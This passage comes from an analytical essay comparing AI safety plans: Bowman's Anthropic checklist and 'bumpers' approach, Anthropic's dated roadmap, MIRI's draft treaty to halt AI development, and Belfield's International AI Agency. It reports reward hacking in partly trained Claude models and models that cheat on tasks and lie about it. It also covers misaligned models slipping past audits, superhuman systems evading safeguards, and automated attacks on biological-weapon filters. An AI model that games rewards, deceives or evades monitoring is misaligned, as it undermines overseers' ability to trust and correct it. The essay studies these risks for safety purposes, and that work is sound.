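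The other four goals continue through the chapter. The company evaluates its models constantly, since any advance in technique may give them new abilities. It releases dangerous but useful systems carefully, perhaps only to vetted partners. It treats AI welfare as a major priority, and it offers tools that help people and institutions make high-stakes decisions. Chapter 3 has no goals, because Bowman hopes the company will have no major decisions left to make by then.

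### Staying at the frontier

Bowman calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority in Chapter 1", subject to possibly very demanding safety constraints. He argues that a company that can't find enough compute, or misses an important change in methods, loses most of its chance to contribute to safety. A company that stays near the frontier while being demonstrably safe also shows its rivals that safety is commercially practical.

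This establishes that Anthropic needs frontier models to do its own safety work on them, but not that the world is safer with one more company at the frontier. Commenters complained that Bowman had ignored race dynamics, which matter for his order because a strong competitor pushes the others to move faster. That shortens Chapter 1, when nearly all the other preparations have to happen. Bowman doesn't weigh this drawback. People can also study frontier models without building them. Anthropic, for example, has recently committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get.

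The best defence of staying in the race came later, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is plausible where rivals won't stop. But every company can use the same argument, so it supports rules that bind all of them at least as well as it supports staying in the race. Anthropic accepts this, and says the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

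The same policy weakens the safety constraint that Bowman attached to this goal. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Since February 2026, the policy has committed Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety and it has not yet matched them. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. But it has not committed to finishing its preparations first when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to skip them.

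### Harmless first, then useful

Bowman argues more fully for making early TAI safe before relying on its research. The company needs a lot of useful work from these systems "without anything going off the rails". He accepts imperfect alignment at this stage because the company won't yet trust AI with its most important decisions and will probably catch misbehaviour before it becomes a global catastrophe. To guard against misbehaviour, he would use monitoring, human spot checks and automated attacks that test the safeguards. Researchers would also build small, deliberately misaligned systems to see whether these can get past the safeguards.

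The company first finds an adequate alignment solution for systems at about the level of human experts, then uses those systems to help with the harder problem of aligning more capable ones. This order avoids a circular dependency in which the company needs AI to solve alignment but needs alignment before it can use the AI.

Bowman requires a more general alignment solution than his order of steps needs. He concedes that a company might get by with aligning only an in-house research assistant under heavy expert monitoring. He rejects this as too delicate because he wants the company to release TAI widely and soon, both to benefit the public and to stay in business. Those are reasons to want a more general solution, but safety research could begin with the in-house assistant.

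Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that another prerequisite, protection from the best-resourced state attackers, comes too late. Bowman asks for it only during Chapter 2, although he predicts that TAI weights will be among the most sought-after resources in history. Greenblatt thinks a company needs this protection by the time AI makes its researchers five times as productive. He would expect TAI to speed up AI research more than tenfold, because by Bowman's definition it can replace AI researchers.

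Bowman could reply that stricter security would be too disruptive. He describes ASL-4 security as about the most a company can do without heavily interfering with its research, and the next level might require cutting researchers' machines off from outside networks. Greenblatt grants that this would be a heavy burden, especially if done in a hurry, but that is a reason to start early. Anthropic's experience supports this. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolation soon. The engineering therefore has to begin in Chapter 1, even if the strictest measures can wait until Chapter 2.

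### The missing middle step

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the plan to that of the Underpants Gnomes, cartoon characters whose business plan has a blank between collecting underpants and making a profit. In his version, the first step is preparation, the second is a row of question marks where AI systems do our homework, and the last is profit. He agreed that a company that carried out the list would be in a vastly better position, but he found no explanation of how to do the safety work properly or why this list would be enough. Greenblatt similarly complained that Bowman names no concrete research bets that could lead to a perfect solution of alignment. Marius Hobbhahn, in *What's the short timeline plan*, found the list insufficient for the stakes, but granted that Bowman had probably not intended it as an extensive plan.

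The best reply reduces what the middle step requires. According to *Alignment is not solved*, people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. The essay describes several parts of that research where progress can be measured. For example, automated audits can measure the alignment of models in use, and automated attacks can measure how well safeguards contain a hostile model. For other parts, researchers could write a marking scheme and refine it until it is hard to cheat.

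This gives Chapter 2 a definite first product and a way to tell whether some of the work is going well. It doesn't show that the AI researchers will then find the perfect solution Bowman needs before Chapter 3. So Mowshowitz's objection is weaker against the start of Chapter 2 than against its end.

### Who decides at the end

Bowman expects that by Chapter 3, governments and other important organisations will be so heavily involved that the company will no longer make most large decisions. He says the company should help to pass any that remain to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well, though some of these institutions may not exist yet.

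Bowman's reason for the transfer is that a private company lacks the legitimacy to decide society's future, but he says much less about how the recipients become ready. The closest he comes in Chapter 1 is calling for widely trusted outside bodies to judge safety cases. He considers creating such bodies the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic can't directly address, since they must be independent of the companies they judge. Greenblatt thought Anthropic could do more to help.

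Wei Dai, who has long written about the philosophical side of AI safety, argued that the plan needs some reason to expect developers, or the governments that can coerce them, to steer AI well and not be corrupted by power, because Bowman defines alignment as letting developers steer their systems with confidence. Dai also objected that the plan requires very fast progress on hard philosophical questions, yet Bowman mentions wisdom only once, at the end. Another commenter distinguished AI that follows instructions from AI that does good. The commenter was content for the safety case to stay vague for now, but wanted the list to include one for AI that does good as well.

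In Bowman's defence, a company that tried to settle these questions alone would be overstepping, and he says he would look to an outside consensus on what counts as harmful. His tools for decision-making, due towards the end of Chapter 2, could also help institutions deliberate. But the final step depends on institutions that don't yet exist, and Bowman gives nobody the job of building them, so it is unclear whether anyone outside Anthropic will be able to settle the questions.

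Greenblatt proposed a more specific exit, in which developers stop for a time at AI roughly as capable as the best human experts and trustworthy enough that people can defer to it on questions they cannot check. Ideally, these systems would be somewhat less clever than top experts but compensate with speed and knowledge. They should then have at least three years before competition requires anyone to build something substantially smarter. Even before people fully trust them, the systems could help secure that time, for instance by improving satellite tracking of data centres and other ways of verifying an agreement. Once trusted, they could decide how to use the time, and might recommend a longer delay or an entirely different kind of AI.

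Greenblatt's plan doesn't require anyone to solve the alignment of superhuman AI by the end of Chapter 2, but someone has to stop everybody else from building it, and he would have the US government and its allies do this. One commenter replied that the government could not and would not enforce a worldwide moratorium at that point, at least not without using the new AI in unsafe ways. That is the strongest objection to Greenblatt's plan, but Bowman's is also in trouble if a moratorium is impossible, because it then needs a perfect technical solution in whatever time competition allows. Greenblatt's order is better justified because he plans for the delay, though he can't guarantee it. He also doesn't think that stopping at human-level systems makes them safe, and he put the risk from them at about 25% if developers make only a token effort.

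### Bumpers: going ahead without a full understanding

In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (April 2025), Bowman returned to the start of the checklist's Chapter 2. Ideally, researchers would understand alignment well enough by then to tell whether an attempt to align a model had worked. He thinks they probably won't, because that could take many years and he doesn't expect developers to wait, given little regulation and strong competition.

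He therefore proposes trial and error. He compares ways of detecting misalignment to the bumpers over a bowling lane's gutters, which let a child hit some pins even with poor aim. The company trains a model and audits it at several points, using many methods at once, such as examining its internal workings. When an audit finds a warning sign, researchers look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. Once the model appears well aligned, the company releases it but keeps monitoring it, and if a serious warning sign appears, researchers repeat the process.

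Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. Partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed signs of reward hacking on coding tasks, which means finding ways to score well without doing the task as intended. Changes to the training partly fixed the problem.

The approach rests on four premises:

- Known techniques can probably detect dangerous misalignment before it does irreversible harm.
- Ordinary training could plausibly produce a misaligned system.
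- Existing training methods can nevertheless align early systems well enough under good conditions.
- Researchers are unlikely to develop a theory soon that reliably predicts whether a given attempt will succeed.

Bowman's argument depends mostly on the first claim. He supports it by saying there have been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he might not know about a case that escaped every test. He proposes a better check, in which researchers who know all the defences try to build a misaligned model that gets past them. If they succeed, the defences are inadequate, but failure is only modest evidence of safety, since a model can be misaligned in many ways.

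Repetition creates a further problem, and a simple calculation shows why. Let p be the chance that one training attempt produces an aligned model, and q the chance that a misaligned model passes every audit. Assume that aligned models always pass and that attempts are independent. The chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is then

(1 − p)q ÷ (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose q, the chance that a misaligned model passes the audits, is 1%. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, the company needs about two attempts, and the model that passes has a 1% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, the company needs about fifty attempts, and the model that passes has a roughly 50% chance of being misaligned. The audits are equally good in both cases, so a long run of failures is a reason to distrust the eventual success. The risk could be even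 higher, because each adjustment may select for models that evade the tests. Bowman thinks that a full set of excellent bumpers might hold up for thousands of rounds, but that two or three bumpers could fail within a handful. He would change plans if attempts kept failing in consistent ways, but he doesn't say how many failures it would take.

Bumpers change the order by letting a developer start Chapter 2 without a thorough understanding of alignment. The developer instead needs to be able to detect misalignment and retrain the model, and researchers can pursue the deeper understanding later with AI help. Bowman's case for starting Chapter 2 is also more complete than it was in 2024 because he now considers the risk of waiting. A company that is slow to trust early systems may miss its chance to use them to prepare for much stronger ones.

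It doesn't do the same for Chapter 3. Bowman expects the approach to start failing with substantially superhuman systems, since existing training may no longer align them and they may get around the bumpers in ways no human tester imagined. He hopes early AI researchers will have produced something better by then. The loop may also be slow and expensive, in which case it works only if competitors and regulators leave the company enough time.

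### Anthropic's dated roadmap

Bowman attached no dates to his goals, but Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. It introduced the roadmap in February 2026 with the third version of its scaling policy. These goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic publicly grades its progress on them. Like Miotti with his 20 years, Anthropic describes the goals as a "forcing function". The version of 19 October 2026 overlaps with the Checklist as follows.

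| Related goal in the Checklist | Anthropic's goal | Date or status |
|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | Harden internal systems across the board | 1 July 2027 |
| Safeguards that look for patterns across many conversations | Investigate attacks automatically, starting with cyber attacks | 1 January 2027 |
| Automated attacks on safeguards | Outperform the public "bug bounty" at finding weaknesses | Completed by October 2026 |
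| Monitoring of AI systems and staff | Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI check them | 1 January 2027 |
| Alignment of early TAI | Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | Due 1 October 2026; retired 19 October |
| Independent judges of safety | Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 |
| None | Propose ways for governments to target the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 |

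The completed goal shows how useful a clear exit condition can be. Anthropic had offered people rewards for getting past the filters that block help with biological weapons. It then had an automated system attack three generations of those filters on the same eight questions. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations, and it took one to two days, compared with weeks or months for the human contests.

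The alignment goal called for systematic oversight of the training data and for alignment assessments that draw on interpretability, with the methods tested on intentionally misaligned models. Anthropic says it carried out the assessments but did less of that testing than it had intended. Its oversight of the data found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so it stopped doing it routinely. Anthropic is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective. For now, its roadmap has no dated goal for the problem that Bowman puts at the centre of Chapters 1 and 2, and none for aligning substantially superhuman systems or for AI welfare.

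The dates also fit poorly with Anthropic's own forecast. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the general hardening of its security is not due until July. Bowman's checklist puts strong security before such systems, and a fixed date can't guarantee that order because the systems may be ready first.

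Anthropic has given a more precise test for that moment than Bowman did. It will count AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI probably causes the overall rate of progress to double. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of 9 in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. The first condition resembles the beginning of Bowman's Chapter 2, while the second looks more like its end. Anthropic treats them as one threshold, which fits Greenblatt's expectation that AI able to replace researchers would also greatly speed up AI research.

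Once a model crosses that threshold, outside experts must review Anthropic's risk report if the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision, in some cases with approval from the board and a supervising trust. Bowman had suggested that the board commit to deferring to outside bodies once competent ones exist, but Anthropic has not given the reviewers a veto.

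## MIRI's proposed halt and its staged route to a treaty

Bowman's plan relies on early AI systems to do alignment research that people can't finish in time. Scher and colleagues call this "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". Early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also have to align the early systems or get useful work out of misaligned ones, and the MIRI team doubts that anyone could be justifiably confident of either. The team wants governments to halt AI development before such systems exist, for decades if necessary, until someone can build superintelligence safely.

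The paper, published in November 2025, is mainly a draft agreement with fifteen articles. Appendix B lists measures that governments could take immediately, and Appendix C describes six stages, from a first joint declaration to the eventual building of superintelligence.

### What the agreement would restrict

The United States and China would lead the coalition, since most frontier development happens there. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and update the detailed rules, and either country could veto its decisions.

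The draft sets three limits on training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs advance approval, and inspectors can pause it.
- Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

People could go on using models that predate the agreement, however much compute went into them.

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much compute, and a run at the limit costs around a million dollars. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the figure as a precaution, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs. The team admits it is gambling that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the halt begins, and that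 secret research afterwards won't make 10^22 enough.

To enforce these limits, governments would move any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and together perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that speed, someone breaking the limits would need about two years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

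Better algorithms would shorten that time, so the draft also restricts research. It would forbid work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work that would help developers evade inspectors, such as methods for spreading a training run across many sites. Medical, industrial and other narrow applications would remain legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. The boundary of the ban is still vague. When a reader asked about it, a team member replied that they had no good answers yet on the details.

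### Why the halt comes before alignment

The case for halting first is that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop a dangerous ability, so a government that waits for clear signs may act only after a company has trained the dangerous system. A limit on training would then be too late, and governments would also have to control who runs existing models and for what purpose, which is more intrusive. The same would apply once an AI could do AI research, since it might find algorithms that make up for limits on hardware. Waiting also lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret data centres.

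The paper points out that developers have failed at tasks easier than alignment, such as stopping users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or stopping models from cheating on their tasks and lying about it, but it doesn't try to prove that alignment is hard. The MIRI team also argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, so a reader can accept the plan's order without believing that disaster is likely.

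One country can't gain enough time by pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker said that racing ahead of China, unlike a treaty, would leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

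This is a good argument for solving alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence, but it is less decisive about where to stop. The MIRI team says that the frontier models of 2025, which took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train, were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. One critic of the proposal would let developers continue up to the most capable systems they can control, because these would be better research assistants and experimental subjects. Plan A, the main rival proposal, takes this approach.

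The same critic complained that the paper blurs the claim that the halt must last for decades with the claim that it might have to. The team's argument supports only the weaker claim. The team grants that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but wants an agreement that can last much longer in case five years is not enough. It also expects governments to need years to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

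### From a joint declaration to superintelligence

Scher and colleagues introduce the stages as "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". MIRI called them "our recommended rollout phases" in a post a week after the paper came out, but its *Summary* of the agreement again presents them as one way countries might reach a deal. The appendix says that each stage reinforces the next, which is weaker than saying that the next can't begin without it.

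In Stage One, the American and Chinese heads of state issue a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries start tracking chips and research, and working on ways to verify later limits.

The tracking gives inspectors an independent estimate of how many chips a country owns, which they need to check whether it has reported them all. Intelligence agencies need time to produce that estimate. The team gives less reason to think that the declaration will lead to further steps. The declaration has a precedent in a 2024 agreement between the two countries about AI and nuclear weapons, which it builds on. But a government can keep a promise about how it will use AI while developing AI as fast as it can.

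That is roughly what happened in November 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American labs needed to keep their lead. Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

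Stage Two adds secure channels between senior officials, so that neither country mistakes a sudden advance in AI for preparation for an attack. The two governments also send each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and the data centres that run them, and give notice of large training runs. Other countries start to disclose similar information voluntarily, using the bilateral reports as a template. The stated reason for the channels is plausible. The reports would also help with Stage Three, because inspectors need declarations to check, though the appendix doesn't make this argument.

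Part of Stage Two came before the military pledge. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for serious incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. But the two governments evidently didn't need a new pledge to agree on a channel, so the order of these two steps is a matter of convenience.

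In Stage Three, the United States and China lead negotiations on the training ban, the chip rules and the research limits. Meanwhile, they test methods for checking what chips are doing, and more countries make their own commitments. The testing comes before the halt because each government will want to know that it can catch the other cheating before it gives up its own projects.

The tests need not wait for new inventions, however. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, so the halt could start before tamper-resistant devices are built into them. Those devices would later allow more uses of the chips with fewer inspections.

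The agreement takes effect in Stage Four. Until then, nobody has to stop training anything.

In Stage Five, the world turns to alignment and the other problems blocking safe superintelligence. As in *A Narrow Path*, this work doesn't have to start so late, and the first two stages already include money for safety research. The researchers need the halt to give them enough time to finish. The plan describes Stage Six, in which the world puts their solutions into practice, in a single sentence and gives no test for when the stage may begin.

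The team justifies the whole sequence largely by historical precedent, saying that countries reached past arms-control agreements in a similar way. For example, the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1956, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970. These examples show that governments can proceed by stages, but they don't establish that stages are necessary.

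### Rounding up the chips

The best-argued order in the paper is inside Stage Four. Inspectors would secure the largest clusters first, because these could break the training limit soonest and are the easiest to find. The paper gives a deadline for each size:

| Cluster size (in H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
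| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Except for the very largest clusters, the deadlines fall at about when an illegal run could finish, or slightly before. The run times assume chips working at full speed with 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but if a real training run uses only half of a chip's capacity, the two corrections cancel out.

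Detection methods also vary with the size of the cluster. A site with more than 10,000 chips is visible from satellites and draws enough electricity to need special power lines. For a cluster of 100, the authorities would depend on sales records, compensation for owners who hand over their chips, and sting operations against smugglers. The team estimates that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

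Governments can meet the first deadlines only if they have found the big clusters before the agreement takes effect. This justifies the tracking in Stage One, but not waiting for the political parts of Stages One and Two, because intelligence agencies can count a rival's data centres without the rival's consent.

### What governments could do now

Appendix B makes a stronger claim than Appendix C. MIRI believes the measures listed there "will be necessary" as a basis for future agreements and wants governments to begin immediately, but the list is in no particular order.

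Many measures appear in both appendices, but not at the same point. Tracking chips and researching on-chip controls belong to Stage One, so it makes sense to start them now. Hotlines between American and Chinese officials and exchanges of information about data centres belong to Stage Two, but Appendix B would have governments start these now as well. The MIRI team evidently doesn't think either has to wait for a declaration by heads of state. The main measure missing from Appendix B is a limit on the scale of training.

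Other items don't depend on China. AI companies could tell the US government confidentially about important advances, and the government could set up a team to assess models, put one body in charge of AI strategy and rehearse its response to incidents. These steps would be useful even if no treaty followed.

Another item on the list is for governments to keep advanced chip production within a small group of countries, but current policy may work against the plan. Bessent told reporters that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. If it catches up, the inspectors will have to monitor a second supply chain.

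### If a halt is urgent, why begin slowly?

Abecassis, one of the paper's authors, has written that MIRI and others want "an immediate and decisive halt". Appendix C reaches the halt only at its fourth stage.

MIRI's plan puts three stages before the halt for political reasons. In mid-2025, the team judged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop. When the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will didn't exist. The early stages are undemanding measures that governments might accept anyway. If a near-disaster or a change in public opinion made leaders willing to halt, they could skip whatever remained of the first three stages. The MIRI team drafted the agreement in advance so that it would be ready.

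MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier research agenda from the same team, gives another argument for preparation. It favours building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI, which would lead to a halt later. Governments that disagree about whether a halt is needed could still agree that they should be able to impose one.

These are good reasons to start with small steps when the alternative is to do nothing. But AI developers keep working during those steps, and we can estimate the effect of this delay from research the paper cites. That research found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore match one that needed 10^24 × 3^t FLOP at the start. To keep the same protection, governments would also have to divide the size of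 the largest unmonitored cluster by 3^t.

| Years before the halt | Equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run in terms of today's methods | Largest unmonitored cluster for the same protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 chips |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | fewer than 2 chips |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | less than 1 chip |
| 9 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | far less than 1 chip |

The MIRI team roughly imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after November 2025. After two years, a developer could legally train a system better than the original DeepSeek-R1. The last row corresponds to the nine years of intermittent talks that preceded START I, the 1991 treaty that cut US and Soviet nuclear arsenals.

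Progress may be faster than this. The title of a December 2025 MIRI post suggests that "catch-up" progress, the reduction in computing power needed to match what somebody has already achieved, might be 60-fold a year. At that rate, small, hard-to-monitor clusters could soon produce what only the largest could produce before. The figure is not an estimate of how quickly anyone will reach superintelligence.

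The team also wants the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research, because limits on training might not be enough after that. Anthropic thinks this could happen as early as 2027, and OpenAI has said it plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the first three stages take as long as the talks before START I, the halt will almost certainly come too late for its original purpose.

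Governments could compensate by setting lower limits when the agreement takes effect, and the draft lets them change the numbers. In an emergency, the Coalition Technical Body could lower a threshold immediately for 30 days, unless the Council objected. But low limits are hard to enforce, and the team already concedes that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters of 16 chips reliably.

A high limit on training compute is easier to check than a low one, so it could come earlier. As the MIRI team notes, people are much more likely to notice 100,000 chips doing a run of 10^26 FLOP than 1,000 chips doing one of 10^24. Appendix C includes no early cap, but the two governments could cap only the very largest runs in Stage Two, when they are due to notify each other of them anyway, and tighten the cap as inspections improved. Some runs could evade the cap, since a satellite can show where a data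 centre is but not whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. The cap would still slow the growth in the size of training runs while the diplomats were negotiating.

### Ending the halt

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once several conditions hold:

- Alignment researchers have a record, several years long, of solving the problems they take on.
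- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and proliferation.
- A cautious development project is running under global monitoring.

World leaders could add conditions on matters such as unemployment and the concentration of power. The Council would have to agree on any change to the main text, and members would review the agreement every three years.

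Critics who prefer Plan A say this is not an exit plan. They argue that the halt would slow the research that could end it, because it would ban much of the work on AI and stop researchers from building more capable models to study. One of them also reported that such a regime often breaks down in war games, which makes it risky to count on it holding for decades.

A defender of the treaty replied that its governing body could revise the limits when researchers produced credible safety cases, and that safety researchers who needed more compute for an experiment could ask for it. The defender thought any more specific plan would be guesswork, since later decision-makers will know more. The critic answered that once the body starts to approve new development, the world is back in Plan A. The defender largely agreed, but didn't see why that counted against the treaty.

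The agreement specifies who may end the halt but is much less clear about what evidence they should accept. The paper doesn't say how many years of success are enough, which problems count, or how many experts have to agree. These gaps are understandable in a first draft, but two governments with different interests could interpret the conditions very differently.

The conditions are also partly circular. Researchers need capable systems to show that their methods work on capable systems, but the halt prevents anyone from building these systems until the methods have been shown to work. The draft would let researchers study the frontier models that existed before the halt and retrain them with up to 10^23 FLOP, and the Coalition Technical Body could authorise special runs for safety purposes. That may be enough to establish a good record on existing models, but it can't show that the same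 methods would hold for a superintelligence. At some point, the Council would have to permit a more capable system and monitor it closely. The monitored project in the last condition could build up to such a system in small steps, but it would then have to start before the halt had fully ended.

Because the Council needs consensus, neither the United States nor China could relax the rules alone if it grew impatient with the halt. But either country could also stop the Council from tightening the limits, which would become less effective if algorithms kept improving despite the research ban.

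A country could also leave by giving 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. One reader doubted that any superpower would sign such terms. A member of the team answered that they had no particular expertise in withdrawal clauses and little confidence in this one, but that leaders who feared superintelligence would see little reason to leave. That may be true of smaller countries, but if the United States or China withdrew, the other would have to enforce the terms against its only equal. The paper mentions stronger safeguards, such as switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, but leaves them out of the draft.

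### States that refuse to join

A halt observed only by cautious countries could make matters worse, because the lead would pass to reckless ones. In November 2025, MIRI responded to this objection by proposing rewards for joining and penalties for staying out. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Non-members would lose the right to import AI chips and the machines that make them, and members could refuse to buy their AI services.

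The argument depends mostly on the chip supply chain. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the vast majority of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs, and three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. If all the countries involved joined, a country outside the treaty could hardly produce competitive hardware, and its existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest.

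The halt can begin without every country. If the United States and China stopped together, they would have perhaps a couple of years to bring in the rest. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would have to join early, because the coalition can't deny chips to outsiders without them. Appendix C doesn't include this requirement and refers only to "additional countries".

The MIRI team compares its approach to the treatment of North Korea and Iran, but the comparison is not very reassuring. The paper acknowledges that sanctions hurt North Korea but did not stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel also acquired them, outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has survived these failures, but the team believes that a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone.

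For this reason the draft goes beyond sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware of anyone trying to build a superintelligence, even in a country that had not signed. The action would have to be proportionate and end when the threat did, and the Council would review it. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they expect a clear threat to deter better than a vague one. Members promise not to treat such an attack as an act of aggression, but a country outside the coalition has made no such promise. If that country has nuclear weapons, the attack could start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to help avoid.

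Denying chips is much safer than bombing data centres, but it works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of chips. MIRI thinks a country with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. Research published before the halt would shorten that time, so moving slowly through the first three stages would also make it harder to deal with the states that never join.

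## Belfield's five steps to an International AI Agency

MIRI's agreement would stop frontier development until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would let it continue under growing supervision. He wrote *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. It describes four institutions:

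- Domestic regulation: companies tell their government about the largest training runs in advance, protect their models from theft, account for the use of their data centres and share the results of safety tests. Regulators might later have to approve a run or a release.
- An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA): it writes common safeguards, checks that countries and companies keep them, and helps to spread the benefits of AI.
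- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: members refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that the agency has not found compliant.
- A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, which trains frontier models itself and may eventually absorb competing projects.

Belfield gives each institution its own numbered phases. He calls these paths "stylized" and expects them to take years or decades.

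Access to chips is the main reward for taking part. Companies that reject the rules and countries that stay outside the agency can't accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. Chips become outdated within a few years, so nobody can escape the rules for long by stockpiling them.

Belfield's plan works only while frontier AI needs enormous amounts of compute. He thinks a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, on tens of millions of chips drawing five gigawatts. Governments would then need to watch only five to ten companies. He concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, removed the need for such data centres.

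The United States and its allies already restrict sales of advanced chips, so they can offer to relax the restrictions for countries that accept supervision. Without these existing controls, the agency and the chips agreement would each depend on the other, because countries would join the agency to get chips, but members couldn't make exports conditional on compliance until the agency was able to judge it.

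### What each step is meant to supply

Belfield mostly explains how each of the five steps to the agency would help the next, and seldom says that a step would be impossible without the one before it.

| Step | What it supplies to the next | Does the next step have to wait? |
|---|---|---|
| National AI safety institutes evaluate the GPT-5 generation of models | Evidence of how serious the risks are, and experience of where test methods differ | No |
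| The institutes build a network | Shared test methods that countries can adopt as standards | No |
| Governments develop safeguards through the AI summits | Rules to check companies and countries against | Only in part, since companies have already made promises that others can check |
| Monitors check compliance, at first from published documents and later by remote cryptographic tests | Monitoring features on chips for inspectors to examine | Only in part, since inspectors can count chips without them |
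| Inspectors try out audits of data centres | – | – |

The best argument for starting with evaluations is political. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" objected that the major powers agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree about AI. Belfield answers that evaluations can settle part of this disagreement by showing, for example, how much a model helps someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Governments that have seen such results may be more willing to accept common rules. But governments can set up a network or hold a summit while the results are still coming in.

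The first AI summit took place at Bletchley Park in 2023, a year before the institutes formed their network and two years before the evaluations that Belfield puts first. He knew this, since he presents the path as building on work already under way. His order is therefore about which work should mature first, and is no reason to delay starting the rest.

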